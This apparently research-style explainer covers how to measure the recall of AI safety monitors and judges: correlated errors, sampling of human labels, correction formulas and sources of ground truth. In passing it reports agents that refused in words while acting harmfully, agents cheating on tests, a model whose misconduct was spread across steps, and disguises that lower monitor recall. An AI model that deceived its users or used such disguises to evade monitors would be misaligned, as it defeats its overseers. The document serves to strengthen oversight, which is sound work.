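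| Teacher and student | Outside model | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 560 |
| Flag | Pass | 140 |
| Pass | Flag | 240 |
| Pass | Pass | 1,060 |

The teacher and student always agree. The method assumes that their errors are independent, in which case they could always agree only if neither made any errors. It therefore counts their verdicts as correct, which gives 700 harmful exchanges and 1,300 harmless ones.

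| Quantity | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 35% |
| Recall of teacher and student | 70% | 100% |
| Recall of outside model | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate of outside model | 0% | 18.5% |

The estimates reproduce all four counts exactly, so checking their fit to the data would not reveal a problem. They treat the 240 harmful exchanges that only the outside model caught as its false alarms. If the developer put the teacher's estimated recall into Obradović's bounds, the student would also appear perfect.

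Mistakes that are only partly correlated cause the same kinds of error. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Across 504 combinations of settings, the basic method typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and sometimes by about 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was and overestimate how often the other two tests raised false alarms.

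Standard checks identified the correlated pair as the cause in only 10% to 12% of the simulations, and in 50% to 65% they pointed to the two tests whose errors were independent. The example above suggests why. If the developer adds a second outside model that also catches 80% of harmful exchanges independently, the two outside models will both flag 192 of the 300 that the teacher missed. If the method still treats the teacher's verdicts as the truth, those 192 will look like shared false alarms, far more than the roughly 44 that independent errors would produce, and the outside models will seem to be the pair with correlated errors.

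Gorbett and colleagues found similar failures with real models. They used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate each model's error rate, then took the lower rate in each pair of models as a ceiling on the pair's shared error. The measured shared error exceeded this ceiling in 51 of 78 pairs for text answers about film reviews, but in only 9 of 105 pairs for simple facts.

A latent class model can allow for correlation if the researcher knows where it occurs. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026), Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues found that including the right correlations improved the estimates substantially, though the results varied. When they didn't specify the correlations in advance, the method often failed to converge if the pattern was complex. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023),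 Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues note that researchers often don't know whether two tests are correlated, or whether the correlation occurs in sick people, healthy people or both.

The developer of a distilled monitor at least knows that the student's errors are correlated with the teacher's. Modeling this correlation adds unknowns, so the student, the teacher and one outside model no longer provide enough data, and the developer needs at least two outside models. The outside models' errors must be independent of the teacher's and of each other's, or the developer must model those correlations too. Language models from different companies often make correlated errors.

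### Errors that every judge shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a more general limit for groups of judges that give numerical scores. They write each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus that judge's error, after allowing for any fixed bias. Now raise the true quality of some responses and lower that of others by any amount $h$, and subtract the same $h$ from every judge's error:

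$$\text{score}=q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h).$$

Judges' scores, and the disagreements between them, can't distinguish a group of accurate judges from a group that all make the same mistake, because both groups can produce the same scores. If every judge gives a request a harm score of 0.05, the request may be harmless, or it may be harmful and every judge may have missed it. Adding more judges with the same error doesn't help tell these two cases apart.

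The proof doesn't rule out methods that add assumptions or use an outside source of truth. The consistency floor works because exactly one claim in each pair is true, and latent class models work when the assumed pattern of correlation is right. Without such an assumption, the developer needs what Afrin and Shihab call an anchor, a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judges.

An imperfect anchor's mistakes look like errors that all the judges share. If the judges' shared error has a variance of 4 and the anchor's own error has a variance of 1, comparing the judges with the anchor would give a shared variance of 5. With two anchors whose errors are independent of each other and of the judges', the developer can measure the judges' errors against each anchor and calculate the covariance between the two sets of results. The anchors' errors cancel on average, leaving the correct value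 of 4. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge, because two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

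## How should a limited number of human labels be spent?

Measuring a monitor's recall takes many more human labels than measuring its precision. Precision depends only on the exchanges the monitor flagged, which are few enough for people to read. Recall also depends on the harmful exchanges it missed, which are scattered among a very large number of harmless ones.

### What the labels find

In the example of a million exchanges, the original student and its teacher disagreed on 220. If people label all 220, they find the 70 harmful exchanges that only the student missed and 150 false alarms by one model or the other, but none of the 300 harmful exchanges that both models missed.

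Flagged exchanges are also worth labelling. The student flagged 1,180, and labelling a random 300 of them would estimate its precision (53.4%) to within about five percentage points. With 1,300 labels, people could check every exchange that either model flagged and would find 700 harmful ones, 630 of which the student flagged.

The shared misses are among the other 998,700 exchanges, at a rate of about one in 3,330. A random sample of 3,000 would contain 0.9 of them on average, and there is a 41% chance that it would contain none. Finding none proves little. When $n$ random labels turn up nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 labels the limit is 0.1%, so there could still be about 1,000 shared misses, and the student's recall could be as low as

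$$\frac{630}{700+1{,}000}\approx 37\%.$$

If there were no shared misses, recall would be 90%. More random labels narrow this range slowly. Measuring recall to within about four points would take about 240,000 labels, 800 times as many as the precision estimate requires.

Other fields have the same difficulty. Lawyers who search large document collections check how many relevant documents they missed, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. In the million exchanges, that margin would be about 20,000 exchanges, or 20 times the number of harmful ones. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), on measuring rule-breaking content on Facebook and Instagram, says that for very rare violations the company can often give only an upper limit, such as four views in 10,000.

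Small samples also tend to make recall look better than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) considers a search that finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. If people label 100 of the 2,000 documents the search returned and 100 of the 100,000 it left behind, the recall estimate averages 31%. About one time in 20, the sample of documents left behind contains no relevant ones, and the estimate is 100%. People who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small. Reporting a confidence interval removes most of that incentive, although Webber found that the commonly used interval, which assumes a normal distribution, often fails to contain the true recall.

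### Looking where misses are likely

Stratified sampling uses labels more efficiently. The developer divides the unflagged exchanges into groups, called strata, and labels a larger share of the groups where harm seems more likely. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ exchanges, and people find $k_h$ harmful ones among the $n_h$ they label, the student's estimated recall is

$$\hat r=\frac{630}{700+\sum_h N_h\,k_h/n_h}.$$

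The weights $N_h/n_h$ keep the extra sampling of risky groups from exaggerating the amount of harm.

Suppose a signal marks 10,000 of the 998,700 unflagged exchanges as suspicious, and people label 1,000 of those and 2,000 of the rest. The benefit depends on how many of the 300 shared misses are among the suspicious exchanges. The figures in the first column are invented.

| Signal | Shared misses people would find, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
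|---|---|---|
| None: 3,000 random labels | 0.9 | 320 |
| The student's own score, which marks 10 of the 300 | 1.6 | 380 |
| An outside signal that marks 200 | 20 | 230 |
| An outside signal that marks 290 | 29 | 90 |

Sampling by the student's score does worse than random sampling here because the student gives most shared misses a score near zero. Using labels on higher-scoring exchanges leaves fewer for the low-scoring group, which contains nearly all the misses.

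The developer therefore needs signals that the teacher did not use, such as user reports, account history, keywords, or the verdict of a differently built model. Each of these misses some cases. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware is unlikely to report the answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, where some users don't report content they were looking for, and the measured rate of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Account history can help when a person's other conversations show a purpose that isn't clear from a single exchange.

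Even a good outside signal can leave a wide interval around the recall estimate. Suppose the signal marks 200 of the shared misses, and people find 20 harmful exchanges among the 1,000 suspicious ones they label and none among 2,000 others. They would then estimate 200 shared misses and a recall of 70%. The 20 harmful exchanges are solid evidence of a problem, because they imply that recall is at most about 76%. But by the rule of three, the group that looked safe could contain almost 1,500 more misses, which would put recall at about 26%. If just one of the 2,000 exchanges labeled from that group had been harmful, the estimated number of misses would have risen by 494 and the recall estimate would have fallen to 45%.

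Oversampling can show that a monitor is worse than it looked, but it is much less effective at showing that a monitor is good. For that, the developer needs either a signal that leaves almost no misses in the apparently safe group or a very large number of labels from that group.

### How far to trust the signal

Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of dividing content into groups. The chance is proportional to the item's views multiplied by a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item can be selected. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance. Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, this sampling method raised the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

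Dobi and colleagues also simulated less accurate risk scores. The intervals widened by 27% with a moderately degraded score and by 63% with a badly degraded one, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average. As long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Relying too heavily on the signal is costly, though. In the simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. The sample then contains a few items that had very little chance of selection, and their weights are enormous. Kish's effective sample size measures the damage. If the weights are $a_i$, it is

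$$\frac{(\sum a_i)^2}{\sum a_i^2}.$$

If 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the 100 labels are worth about four.

Sorting cases into groups, then sampling suspicious cases more often within each group, gives some protection when the scores used to pick them are poor. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this on six data sets. On breast cancer data, favouring cases with suspicious scores did slightly worse than random sampling, but favouring them within groups cut the average squared error by about 40%. On images of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen within groups gave about a ninth of the error of 100 labels chosen at random. In some tests, using the scores without groups did better.

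Those scores came from the classifier itself, for example from its uncertainty, so they help to find mistakes the classifier was unsure about. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) also used the model's own scores in an experiment. Taking 60 cases from each of ten bands of a language model's scores cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. But that model's recall was 95%, so it can't have had many confident misses. The lowest error rate in the six data sets was 0.44%, about 15 times the rate of shared misses among the unflagged exchanges.

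### Letting early labels direct later ones

In theory, the best division of labels depends on each group's size and how much the true answers vary within it. The estimate of the total is most precise when $n_h$, the number of labels spent on group $h$, is proportional to $N_hS_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of items in the group and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of their true labels. The developer doesn't know $S_h$ in advance, but could guess it from a model's confidence or estimate it from a first round of labels, as adaptive sampling does.

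Allocating human labels by an automatic judge's confidence can make estimates much less accurate. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, estimated how often 19 question-answering systems gave answers that their cited evidence supported. Allocating labels this way cut the squared error by 49.5% for one system but raised it by 71.7% for another. For the second system, the judge was almost certain about the answers in its top group, so that group received five labels instead of 25, but people found that only 77% of its answers were supported. A teacher model that confidently passes a type of attack would likewise leave that type with too few human labels.

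Liu and colleagues found that artificially increasing the judges' confidence raised the error in 26 of 27 settings, while decreasing their confidence lowered it in 20.

Adaptive sampling had mixed results. With a cautious rule that moved only part of the way towards the division suggested by the first labels, it beat the confidence-based division for 17 of the 19 systems. On tasks where people chose the better of two answers, it beat the confidence-based division in only one of eight settings. The usual 95% intervals for the 19 systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the first labels both influenced which labels came next and counted in the estimate.

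Using early results to decide where to spend the remaining labels is riskier when harm is rare. Suppose the apparently safe group contains 988,700 exchanges, including 100 harmful ones that both models missed. If the developer labels 500 exchanges from this group at random in the first round, there is a 95% chance of finding none of the 100. If the group were then treated as harmless, every remaining label would go elsewhere. The developer should reserve a fixed number of labels for this group, whatever the first round finds.

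Liu and colleagues suggest starting more simply, by dividing cases into groups by score, labeling the same proportion of each group, and taking the weighted average. On the preference tasks, leaving out the grouping raised the squared error by between 7% and 62%. This approach is sensible when both answers are common, as they were in all of their data. But when only one exchange in 3,330 is harmful, proportional sampling is little better than random sampling, so it is hard to avoid oversampling some groups.

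### Correcting machine labels with human ones

A developer can also have a model label a large test set and use a small number of human labels to correct the result. Let $p$ be the share of cases the model flags, $q_1$ its recall, and $q_0$ the share of harmless cases it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. It estimates the true share of harmful cases as

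$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 3,000 of 10,000 test conversations and, measured against human labels, catches 80% of harmful conversations and passes 90% of harmless ones. The formula gives $\theta=(0.3+0.9-1)/(0.9+0.8-1)$, or 28.6%, which is about 2,857 harmful conversations. The judge would flag 2,286 of these and 714 of the 7,143 harmless ones, which adds up to the original 3,000.

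The corrected figure is only as certain as the human labels behind it. If people labelled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless conversations, and the judge labelled $n$ in all, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

Only the first term shrinks as the judge labels more conversations. With 400 random human labels in the example, that term contributes 7% of the variance, so a million more labels from the judge would hardly reduce the total.

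Prediction-powered inference combines the labels differently. It starts with the average of the human labels, then adjusts it if the judge flagged a different share of the human-labelled sample than of the whole test set:

$$\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(p-p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that people called harmful, and $p_{\text{sample}}$ is the share the judge flagged. The original version sets $\lambda=1$. A refinement called PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so it relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor. The table applies each method to the 10,000 conversations.

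| Method | Estimate, on average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 30.0% | ±0.9 points |
| 400 human labels alone | 28.6% | ±4.4 points |
| 400 human labels, recall and false alarm correction | 28.6% | ±4.8 points |
| 400 human labels, PPI++ | 28.6% | ±3.3 points |

The judge's uncorrected labels give the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true value. The recall and false alarm correction does slightly worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers, although the correction beat human labels alone on an easier benchmark. By their formula, if one exchange in a thousand is harmful and $q_0=q_1$, both would have to be about 99.9% for the correction to beat human labels alone.

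The correction also becomes very sensitive to errors in the estimated false alarm rate. The teacher flagged 1,200 of the million exchanges, including 70% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the harmless ones. With these exact rates, the formula correctly gives 1,000 harmful exchanges. But suppose the developer knows the teacher's recall and estimates its false alarm rate from 2,000 harmless exchanges, which would include one false alarm on average. If the sample contains none, the corrected total is 1,714. Two false alarms give 286, and three give −429. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that also uses known limits on the judge's error rates, and sensible limits would exclude impossible totals like −429.

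No correction can replace human labels among the unflagged exchanges, where the shared misses are. The teacher gave all 998,700 of these exchanges the same verdict, so within that group $p$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are both zero and prediction-powered inference reduces to the average of the human labels. Even when judges give graded scores, much of the scores' value comes from using them to divide the sample into groups. Liu and colleagues found that after they sorted cases into ten groups by score, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

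### When the correction comes from different traffic

Each method relies on something staying the same between the labelled cases and the cases the developer wants to measure. For prediction-powered inference, it is the judge's average error. Suppose the developer measured that error on a test set in which half the conversations were harmful. The judge from the earlier example would flag 45% of them, so the method with $\lambda=1$ would add five points to later estimates. In traffic where 10% of conversations are harmful, the judge flags 17%, and the correction raises this to 22%, further from the true rate. The recall and false alarm correction gives exactly 10%, because the judge's two error rates haven't changed.

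But those rates often change. If attackers adopt a disguise that lowers the judge's recall from 80% to 40%, the judge flags 13% of the same traffic. Correcting that figure with the old recall gives an estimate of 4.3% harmful conversations, so harm would appear on a dashboard to have fallen by more than half.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting two language models' scores with the same judge error rates reversed their ranking. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. Two judges graded the answers, and both were much worse at grading Gemma's than Qwen's. After the correction, Gemma appeared to be worse by 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

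These errors are large because the denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is small. It is zero for a judge that flags good and bad answers equally often, and for Gemma's answers it was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other. Dividing by 0.1 turns a two-point error in the numerator into a 20-point error in the result. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but still estimated its lead at about 14 points.

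Fiedler recommends reporting each model's denominator with an interval and checking whether the denominators differ between models. This check is useful, but it can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the check showed no clear difference, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

A developer comparing traffic before and after installing a new monitor could easily make the mistake of reusing the judge's old error rates. The monitor blocks mostly blunt requests, so the harmful exchanges that remain are better disguised, and the judge's recall on them is lower. The old error rates would therefore make the monitor look more effective than it is. The developer needs new human labels from the remaining traffic to estimate the judge's new error rates.

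### When the human labels are wrong

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a very careful reviewer can ruin the estimate. Suppose someone labels 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and wrongly calls 0.5% of the harmless ones harmful. That adds 15 false positives to the 0.9 harmful exchanges expected in the sample. The estimated number of shared misses rises from 300 to about 5,300, and the student's estimated recall falls to about 11%.

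Mistakes in the other direction distort the estimate much less. If the reviewer overlooked a fifth of the real shared misses but raised no false alarms, the estimate would average 240 instead of 300, and recall would appear to be 67% instead of 63%.

The damaging mistakes take little extra labeling to fix. Having experts reread every exchange that the first reviewer called harmful would take about 16 extra readings, while having three people label everything would take 6,000. Similarly, when Pinterest's figures jump unexpectedly, Dobi and colleagues send policy experts the violations that most influence the estimate. But rereading only the positives can't recover harmful exchanges that the first reviewer labeled harmless. If a disguise fools both people and the models, more reviewers of the same kind won't help much, and someone with specialist knowledge has to read those cases.

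Disagreement between reviewers is common in safety work. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two people labelled 1,200 chatbot responses without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. They disagreed on 227 (19%) and settled each one together before comparing their labels with the judge's. Settling disagreements first matters because reviewers who already know the judge's verdict may drift towards it.

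The researchers had predicted that the judge would be at least 90% accurate, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, but it was 88.0% accurate with a kappa of 0.517. On adversarial prompts, most of its errors were false alarms, and only about 60% of the responses it labeled harmful were harmful. Nearly all the errors made by the judge that Kumar and colleagues tested were missed harmful responses, so a developer can't assume which kind of error a judge will make more often.

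Some disagreements arise because the policy is vague. At LinkedIn, Le and colleagues treat low agreement between graders on one kind of search as a sign that the written policy doesn't cover that kind of search. The product team debates those cases and writes the outcome into the policy. Clarifying how to grade searches for a person's name, for example, raised the teacher's kappa with the experts from 0.71 to 0.73. Le and colleagues also record which version of the policy each result used, because a change in the policy can look like a change in the system.

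Reviewers need to recheck some agreements as well as disagreements. LinkedIn's experts reviewed only the grades that the teacher disputed, which left any shared mistakes in place. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would show roughly how many such mistakes remain.

Other cases have no single right answer even after experts discuss them. A majority vote gives each one a label but hides the disagreement. Reporting recall with and without the contested cases is more informative. If 150 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges were contested and the student caught 60 of those, its recall would be 63% on the full set and 67% on the clear cases. A developer could reasonably accept some misses among the contested exchanges, but would find the 280 misses among the clear ones harder to excuse.

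## Where can independent ground truth about rare harms come from?

Measuring the example student's recall to within four percentage points takes about 240,000 labels if people label random exchanges. It takes about 560 cases if the developer starts with exchanges already known to be harmful and counts how many the student flags. Developers therefore make or collect harmful cases instead of relying on random samples of ordinary traffic.

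But the smaller test measures something different. Let $r_k$ be the monitor's recall on harm of kind $k$, and let $w_k$ be the share of real harm that is of that kind. Recall in real traffic is then

$$r=\sum_k w_k r_k.$$

A collected test set can estimate the recall $r_k$ for each kind of attack, but not that kind's share $w_k$ of real attacks, because the mix of cases depends on what the developer could find or make. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. If those kinds made up 80%, 15% and 5% of real attacks, the probe's recall would be 87%. If they made up 20%, 30% and 50%, it would be 69%. Without the shares, the developer knows only that recall is between 58% and 91%, assuming that all real attacks resemble one of the three test sets.

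The estimates of $r_k$ can also be wrong, depending on who judged each case harmful and whether the teacher model was used to select it.

### Cases written to be harmful

When experts write an attack and label it themselves, the teacher has no influence on the label. The same is true of a benchmark whose design fixes the labels, such as CyberSecEval. Alfano and colleagues tested the Iris probe on CyberSecEval and found that it caught 78.7% of the harmful requests at its looser threshold.

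Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model write the cases from a policy. If that model is related to the teacher, it may miss the same kinds of harm. For example, if the teacher doesn't recognise destructive orders phrased as routine maintenance, a related model asked for examples of harm probably won't write any orders like that. The test set would then contain no such cases, and checking its labels would not reveal the gap. Filtering can have the same effect, because discarding every generated case that an LLM judge labels harmless also discards the harmful cases it mislabels.

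A safer way to use a language model is to have it reword cases that an expert has already labelled. Kramár and colleagues did this by having Gemini 2.5 Pro write stories around experts' attacks. When they then used the same model as a monitor, it missed 34% of the stories. So a model can produce cases that it fails to recognise, as long as someone else supplies the harm. The researchers' automated check on the answers may still have removed some harmful cases.

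Labelling whole conversations by the attacker's goal can also inflate recall. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that monitors often wrongly flag refusals, and a test with these labels would count those flags as true positives.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, ran into a similar limit with a different kind of constructed test. They gave AI agents a calculator and occasionally corrupted its answers, so they knew exactly which answers were wrong. They had much more difficulty establishing whether the agent had checked an answer. In human review, the labels for checking were the least reliable of those they studied, with a kappa of only 0.29. Experimenters can control what goes into a test case, but someone still has to judge what the AI system did with it.

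The method of generating attacks also has a large effect on the results. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method. The institute considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks represent real ones.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

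Red-teaming can expose harms that both the teacher and the distilled monitor miss, but only if the grader recognises them. The grader is usually another language model, and changing it can change the conclusion. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule-based grader put an attack's success rate at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT grader put the rates at 64% and 36%, making Haiku appear more vulnerable than Sonnet.

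*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

That result sounds worse than it is, because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every answer in the balanced subset and score 50%. We would therefore expect low scores from judges that share many of StrongREJECT's false alarms. The scores don't show that the judges would confuse a plain refusal with a harmful answer. But the judges also shared errors with each other. On answers that the other three had all misjudged, a judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%.

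False alarms by the grader matter most when an attack makes many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 1,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but after the researchers corrected for the grader's false alarms, it had the lowest. If a developer used these false successes to test a monitor, the test would penalize the monitor for correctly passing harmless answers.

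The attacker's skill also affects which cases end up in the test. Alfano and colleagues tried two automated attackers on the same 100 harmful objectives, with up to 256 queries per objective. Their own attacker got Beam to carry out 84 of the objectives, and an established method called PAIR got it to carry out 54. A test set made from PAIR's successes would omit at least 30 objectives that their attacker achieved.

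Replaying recorded attacks measures the monitor's recall on attacks aimed at a different target. The Iris probe flagged 93.2% of the successful attacks by Shade, which had no feedback from the probe. If each successful attack had the same independent chance of escaping detection, an attacker with ten of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the probe. An attacker who could see which attempts raised an alert would probably need fewer.

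The developer can find out how many fewer only by letting attackers work against the monitor itself and recording how much time and how many attempts they need. This measures the effort an attack takes. It can't be converted into recall on real traffic, because most real users are less determined than paid attackers, and a few may be more so. Letting attackers revise their prompts after failures doesn't guarantee a stronger test. Kramár and colleagues first built an attacker that did this after each failure, but it was not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a single rewrite.

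### Cases that an older classifier picked

A test set can contain only harmful exchanges and still give a badly wrong estimate of recall. In the million exchanges, the original student flags 90% of the 700 harmful exchanges that its teacher flagged and none of the 300 that its teacher missed. If the developer builds a test set from harmful exchanges it found through the teacher's flags, the student's recall appears to be 90%, when it is actually 63% across all 1,000 harmful exchanges.

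If the teacher were already blocking traffic and the developer collected only the attacks that got past it, the same student would score 0%. Its true recall is 63%, and collecting more cases in either way would not bring the estimate closer to that figure.

The 2,500 red-teaming prompts that Cunningham and colleagues used in 2025 have the first kind of bias. The same bias limits the correction in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because human labels on the answers that StrongREJECT flagged can remove false successes from an attack's score but can't add the real successes that StrongREJECT missed.

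A developer can make the problem visible by recording how each case came to light and reporting recall separately for each route. The surest remedy is to have people read everything, which is feasible when problems are common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) did this for an ordering agent used by food and drink brands in South-East Asia. People reviewed every transcript in a randomised test set, including those the automatic judge had passed, so they could see what it missed. The judge had low recall. It usually caught problems visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, and missed those that required following the whole conversation, such as an incorrect shopping cart.

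### Outcomes that software can check

When an AI agent acts on a computer, a program can sometimes check whether it did harm. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) presents 356 such tasks, in which agents use real tools, such as a file system and a web browser, inside an isolated environment. After each task, a script checks the final state of the environment for a specific harm, such as a deleted file or a published secret. The task designers decide in advance what counts as harm, and that part of the grading does not rely on a model's judgment.

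GPT-4.1 separately judged each run from the agent's recorded thoughts and actions. The table gives the results for five of the seven agents. The first two columns cover only runs in which the agent reached the risky part of the task.

| Agent | Unsafe according to the script | Unsafe according to GPT-4.1 | Script found harm but GPT-4.1 said "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |
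| GPT-5 | 52.2% | 52.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 32.9% | 51.2% | 9.2% |
| o3-mini | 32.3% | 72.7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 65.8% | 5.7% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the script and the judge gave the same total, but the judge missed at least 30% of the harm that the script found. The judge must also have flagged about as many runs as it missed in which the script found no harm. The totals alone would have suggested that the two methods were interchangeable.

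The scripts also miss harmful attempts that fail and harmful text that changes nothing on the computer. Two experts read 100 of GPT-4o's runs and judged 71.7% of them unsafe, so many of those runs must have left no harm that a script could find. GPT-4.1 labelled only 35.9% unsafe, so it flagged at most half of the runs the experts considered unsafe. One reason is that it often recorded a run as having failed early when the agent had reached the risky part. A monitor trained on such a judge's labels would learn from many mislabelled runs.

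*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents told the user with what they did. The benchmark has 819 cases on a real operating system, and the main results come from 117 of them. GPT-4o checks snapshots of the system against signs of success or failure that people specified beforehand, and separately grades the agent's final reply. Depending on the model, agents refused in words but carried out the harmful action in 2.9% to 4.8% of cases. A grader that read only the reply would therefore have missed 5% to 8% of the harmful actions that agents completed.

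Some of those cases may be grading mistakes. In 351 cases that people checked, GPT-4o misread the system's state in 2.0% and the reply in 4.0%, and either mistake can create a false mismatch. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that misread states are too rare to explain all the mismatches, but they leave misread replies out of that comparison.

A program that can read the exact state tends to be more accurate than a model working from screenshots. In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed checks matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge. The verdicts were about whether the agent finished the task, so this result shows that the method works but doesn't show how well it detects misconduct.

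However, the check has to read the state itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in which the simulated system sends the agent a message confirming a requested change to a record, but no code makes the change. The grader accepts the message as evidence.

Some outcomes are also only loosely related to misconduct. *EvilGenie* (2025) studies programming agents that cheat on their tests. Hidden tests can help catch a program that only appears to work, but a program written without cheating can also fail them if they are faulty or incomplete. Some agents cheated and still failed the visible tests.

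Outcome checks can measure a monitor's recall on completed harm in a test environment. They are of little use when the information itself is harmful, because an answer that explains how to make a weapon leaves no trace on the computer.

### Incidents turned into tests

Real incidents can reveal kinds of harm that both the developer and the teacher missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took kinds of unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. In some cases, each step looked acceptable and only the whole sequence showed the problem. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews entire sessions and can pause them.

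To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. The company gives no counts. Even a monitor that caught all ten incidents in a random sample of ten could have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

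Real incidents are not a random sample, and their bias depends on how people found them. OpenAI credits close monitoring of a limited release with finding failures, but it doesn't say how staff discovered each one. If an existing monitor flagged the failures, a test built from them has the same bias as any other set of cases that a classifier picked. User reports avoid that problem, but they mostly cover harm that the user didn't want.

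OpenAI also notes that a rerun model may not repeat its earlier misconduct, because its behaviour is partly random and the rebuilt environment may differ from the original. If a rerun raises no alert, someone has to check whether the monitor missed misconduct or none occurred. Showing the monitor the recorded session avoids this ambiguity. This works even for a probe, because the developer can recreate the activations by running the recorded text through the guarded model. Alfano and colleagues did this with conversations from other models. However, only a rerun can test whether pausing the session would have prevented the harm.

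### Known cases planted in live traffic

A developer could also send known harmful requests through the live product from test accounts and count how many lead to the right response. This tests the whole system, including the thresholds, the handover between the stages of a cascade and any human review. It would expose a software fault that kept some exchanges from reaching the monitor, which a test on stored transcripts can't do.

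No published account appears to describe a company doing this to measure a safety monitor's recall. The nearest documented example comes from software development. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes an automated quality check that its developers regularly test by planting bad items. The check caught all six obviously bad items in each of 163 rounds. At first it caught only a third of the items that were out of date or otherwise subtly wrong, and two thirds of those that combined real data with false conclusions. After the developers added further checks, it now catches all of both kinds. Because they tuned the system on those items, they need new ones to find out what it still misses.

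*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses planted items, often called canaries, as a way to detect AI systems that cheat on evaluations. It warns that selective cheating may avoid the canaries and recommends reporting results on them separately from ordinary accuracy. Both points also apply to monitors. If 300 planted requests of one kind all raise an alert, the miss rate for that kind is probably below 1%, but real attackers may phrase their requests differently. The result also doesn't measure how common such requests are.

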